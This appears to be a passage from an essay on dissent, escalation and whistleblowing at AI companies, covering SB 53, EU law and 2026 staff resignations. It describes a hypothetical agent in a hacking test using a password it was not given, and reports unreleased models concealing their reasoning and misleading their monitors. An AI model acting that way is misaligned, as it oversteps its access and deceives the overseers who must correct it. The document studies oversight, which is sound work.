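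Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. An engineer who says that her manager ignored a warning could therefore point Apollo to the evidence, but Apollo could not publish her claim on her word alone. thezvi also argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the access of an employee.

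Barkett and colleagues want developers to document each safety objection, answer it in writing, and pass it up through people who are not under pressure to ship the product. They also want safety teams to have the power to delay a release without managers who face that pressure being able to override them.

NASA's reviews of the O-ring damage showed the limits of paperwork, and Barkett and colleagues themselves doubt that adding rules alone would be enough. A manager who has to answer 40 objections a month may soon start giving every one the same standard reply.

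A written answer has two advantages over a conversation. The objector can see whether the manager understood the point, and correct him if not. An auditor can read it a year later, when it may be clear which of them was right. Both depend on the manager giving specific reasons, such as which test result would change his mind. Lawyers may discourage this because a court can obtain the reply. OpenAI now faces several lawsuits in which such documents would help the other side.

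The power to delay a release is more effective than a right to a reply, but safety staff may overuse it if they are blamed for accidents but not for delays. A company could limit their veto to a fixed period, say two weeks, after which the chief executive could override it in writing and would have to tell the board. Griffin's 2006 decision at NASA worked much like this, except that the dissenters chose not to press their objection.

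### One alert under two protocols

Suppose a monitor flags an agent in a hacking test at 02:10 on a Saturday. The agent has logged in to a server with a password it was not supposed to have. Either the test's designer left the password there as part of the exercise, or the agent stole it and is now inside the company's network.

| Time | Weak protocol | Strong protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 02:10 | The alert appears in a chat channel with 200 members | The system pages Priya, the duty officer |
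| 02:20 | Nobody has replied | Priya has not answered, so the system pages her deputy, Tom |
| 02:40 | The test continues | Tom cannot tell whether the password belongs to the test, so the system pauses it |
| 09:30 | An engineer sees the alert, assumes that hacking tests cause such things, and marks it "expected" | The test's designer checks the password and writes down what she finds |
| Monday 09:10 | At a team meeting, somebody asks where the password came from | Priya has decided whether to restart the test, and Tom can object in writing |

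If the alert was false, the strong protocol woke two people and wasted nearly seven hours of computing. If it was real, the agent had half an hour on the network under the strong protocol and 55 hours under the weak one. Suppose the lost night costs $20,000 and an intrusion costs $2 million. The stopping rule then justifies the pause if more than one such alert in 100 is real.

The strong protocol can still fail if Tom, half asleep, decides at 02:35 that the password is part of the test. He has answered in time and given a reason, so the default does not apply. To guard against this, the company could let any one person stop a test but require two to agree before it continues. If each would wrongly clear a real alert 30 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so 9 per cent of the time. But two security engineers who have each seen a hundred harmless alerts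 from hacking tests would probably make the same mistake, so the second person should come from a team that studies how models behave.

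## Reporting outside the chain of command

An employee may follow every internal procedure, including formal dissent, and her company may still continue work she considers dangerous. The economist Albert Hirschman described her remaining choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). "Exit" means leaving the organisation. "Voice" means trying to change it, either from within or by appealing to outsiders. This is broader than the employee voice that management researchers measure. "Loyalty" is the attachment that makes people stay and protest when they could leave.

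Hirschman argued that exit can strengthen or weaken voice. Managers listen more carefully to people who could leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. He had seen this in Nigeria, where the railway's most demanding customers switched to lorries and the service stayed bad. An AI company could lose its most worried safety researchers in the same way, leaving fewer people to raise the next objection.

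Hirschman also noticed that people cannot fully leave an organisation whose output affects everyone. A researcher who thinks her employer's models endanger the public still faces that danger after she resigns.

| Choice | What it can cost the employee | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Keep objecting inside | Promotion, goodwill, a share of responsibility for work she opposes | A change to a particular decision, while she still sees the evidence |
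| Leave quietly | Salary and unvested shares | Little, if managers never learn why she left |
| Leave and speak publicly | The same, plus legal risk and future job offers | Public attention, though rarely a change to one decision |
| Report to a regulator | Her job, if the company identifies her | An investigation by people who can demand documents |
| Give evidence to journalists or outside researchers | Her job and possibly a lawsuit, usually with less legal protection | Fast exposure of a specific problem |

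Employees have more influence when they threaten to leave together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a military project to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days. Staff had used their influence to overturn a decision by the board that oversaw the executives, so collective pressure does not always favour more oversight.

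### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits AI badly

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus, and her company plans to release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, she has no violation to report.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to report a danger outside the company. To show that the danger is real, an employee may need to hand over test results that her employer regards as trade secrets. Without them, an official would have only her word against that of a company with far more technical expertise. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

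Retaliation is also hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues considering an objection may not be able to either.

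### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million at stake. After Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken such shares back, but the threat alone could have kept people quiet.

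In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower protection did not cover risky conduct that was still legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against criticism about risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

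The signatories' most controversial request was that companies should not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. A company could reasonably worry about this, because the employee alone would judge whether the other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that this protection need not apply once an adequate anonymous route existed.

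### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The rules do not cover contractors or most employees in other roles.

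A covered employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger does not have to be illegal, which partly fixes the problem with older laws. But the threshold is high, and someone who had seen OpenAI's agents using their message board in May 2026 might have doubted that what they saw met it.

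Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. A warning can therefore reach the board without the chief executive's agreement, but it may take almost three months.

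The act helps other employees indirectly. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that violates its framework now breaks state law, and California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports the violation. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

If an employee sues for retaliation, she must show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safety executive, this would put more of the burden on the employer.

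### European law

Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. The directive protects far more people than SB 53, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former employees. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so neglecting a serious danger can be a breach.

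Under the directive, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. National authorities that receive reports have similar duties, but may take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. The directive also protects people who go public if earlier reports brought no appropriate action or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

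The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. But it can choose whether to use these powers, and the directive's deadlines bind national authorities, not the Commission.

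Much of the act, including its rule on reporting serious incidents, also applies only once a model is on the European market. European law probably gives little help to an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer dismisses her.

### The American bill

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows that it was referred to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but the bill was still pending on 5 November.

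The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The last category is very close to escalation failure. Under it, an employee could report that managers had ignored a warning without having to show that the danger was illegal.

Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that a worker who suffered retaliation could win back her job and receive twice the pay she had lost. That award would cover her lost pay on average only if she had at least an even chance of winning. With a 30 per cent chance, her average award would be 60 per cent of that pay, before counting legal fees or unvested shares.

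The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The bill has both Democratic and Republican sponsors, so the change in control need not stop someone from reintroducing it.

| Law | Whom staff can tell with protection | What the recipient must do | Must anyone decide whether to stop the work? |
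|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Managers, authorised colleagues, the attorney general, federal authorities | Large companies give monthly updates and inform directors every quarter | No |
| EU law | Internal channels, authorities, the AI Office, sometimes the public | Companies and national authorities follow up and give feedback | No |
| US bill | Managers and the federal government | The bill mainly provides remedies for retaliation | No |

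All three address staff's fear of retaliation more than their doubt that reporting will change anything. The European rules come closest to requiring a decision, because they require diligent follow-up, which means checking the allegation and, where appropriate, dealing with the breach. But none of the deadlines is short enough for a live incident. OpenAI had 14 days between the alert of 27 June and the start of the break-in, and a company could have met California's deadline for monthly updates without sending one in that time.

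### Resignations and public warnings in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Forfeiting the shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as a way of promoting Anthropic.

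Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that racing would force it to cut corners. He was therefore warning about the whole industry, and his resignation is not evidence that Anthropic had ignored a particular report. SB 53 might not have protected him if he had stayed, because he worked on pretraining rather than safety and chose to address the public.

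People more senior than Coxon had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026), and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had already counted at least ten people who had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns. But Coxon's post got more than 115 million views within about a day. It came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when the danger was easier to imagine.

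Other employees then spoke publicly without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also voiced their fears under their own names, and Palisade Research's filmed interviews added more testimony from inside the companies.

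According to the Irish Times, Altman told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress. Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing of these statements, but concern inside the companies had been growing since July, so it is unclear how much he changed the executives' positions. Both statements addressed the pace of the industry, and neither gave employees a new way to stop a dangerous test.

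Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. The group wants to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments, and Mishkin urged those who stayed to consider how to use their leverage. Her advice is close to Hirschman's point that the possibility of exit strengthens voice. There is little evidence so far of what the coalition has achieved.

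David Robinson criticised OpenAI from more direct experience of its safety procedures. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that the company was sprinting between launches and failing to take enough care. He objected to its reliance on "iterative deployment", releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear, and wanted precautions more like those in aviation and nuclear power.

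OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had done both that autumn. This does not fully answer Robinson, because a company can stop after each failure and still act too slowly to prevent the next.

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed to fight for change, but found this nearly impossible at the company's pace. When he left, OpenAI lost someone who knew its safety rules well and was willing to criticise them, which is the kind of loss from exit that Hirschman described.

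On 24 November Axios reported a rift between researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic over unreleased models. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, sources described tests in which staff found the systems difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control. Some models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some staff expected a technical fix, while others wanted training to stop.

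An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. The replies suggest executives knew about the concerns. If so, the dispute was mainly about what to decide, and another channel for giving them the same warning would not have settled it.

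### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. At least two worked on safety and alignment, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, and all three had recently posted about AI safety on X. One had written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy he was allowed to say so.

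OpenAI fired three safety researchers, accusing them of passing material to an outside AI safety organisation, among other things. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the reports identify neither the information nor the organisation. One of the three had been a technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but nothing published links his dismissal to that work.

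The dismissals are therefore not evidence for or against retaliation, but they do show how much it matters who receives a report. SB 53 protects a qualifying report to California's attorney general, but its list of recipients does not include independent evaluators, even if an evaluator would understand the evidence better.

### How often whistleblowing leads to correction or retaliation

The best evidence on whistleblowing comes from cases of financial misconduct. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that employee said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

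That figure covers famous cases in which the employee's identity became public, so it probably overstates the risk of making an ordinary report. Surveys by the Ethics and Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, found that 21 per cent of employees who reported misconduct experienced retaliation in 2013, and 79 per cent in 2020. Employers are unlikely to have become that much harsher in seven years, so changes in the survey may explain part of the rise. Retaliation is clearly common, but nobody has a reliable rate for it, especially at AI companies.

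Whistleblowing seems to lead to some correction. Jaron Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017) compared companies that had faced employees' allegations of financial wrongdoing with similar companies that had not. Accounting irregularities became less likely at the accused companies, and the effect lasted at least two years. Managers may have behaved better because they expected closer scrutiny, even where nobody proved the allegation.

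Internal reports can help too. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million of them in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). Companies with more internal reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Better-run companies may attract more reports, so this does not prove that the reports prevented lawsuits.

These results may not apply well to AI. In a fraud case, an investigator can check the accounts against invoices and bank records, and everyone agrees that fraud is wrong. A warning about an AI model often concerns something that has not happened yet, and competent researchers may disagree about how likely it is. A regulator without its own experts could take months to reach a view.

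### Whether outside channels weaken internal ones

Executives can reasonably object that if staff expect private discussions to reach a regulator or newspaper, they may write less down and share their doubts with fewer people. After a leak, a company may also restrict access to test results, making other teams less likely to notice a danger. Outside channels could therefore increase the silence and structural secrecy they are supposed to overcome.

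The available evidence suggests that most whistleblowers do not bypass internal reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays rewards for reports of securities fraud, said in 2017 that almost 83 per cent of the employees it had rewarded had first raised the matter internally or understood that managers already knew. This figure covers only people whose reports succeeded, and the commission's rules encourage employees to report internally first. If an employee tells her company and then goes to the commission within 120 days, the commission treats her report as made on the date she told the company.

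An outside channel can also make managers take internal reports more seriously, because they know that an employee who gets no answer can go elsewhere. The two employees reportedly emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring and received an answer about the schedule. The executives might have replied more carefully if they had expected a regulator to ask for the emails.

The objection applies more strongly to leaks to the press than to confidential reports to a qualified outsider. A company could reduce leaks by naming an independent organisation that staff may approach with evidence, as the "Right to Warn" signatories proposed. OpenAI's four-month agreement with Apollo Research is a small step towards this, but staff would need a contact who remained available after it ended.
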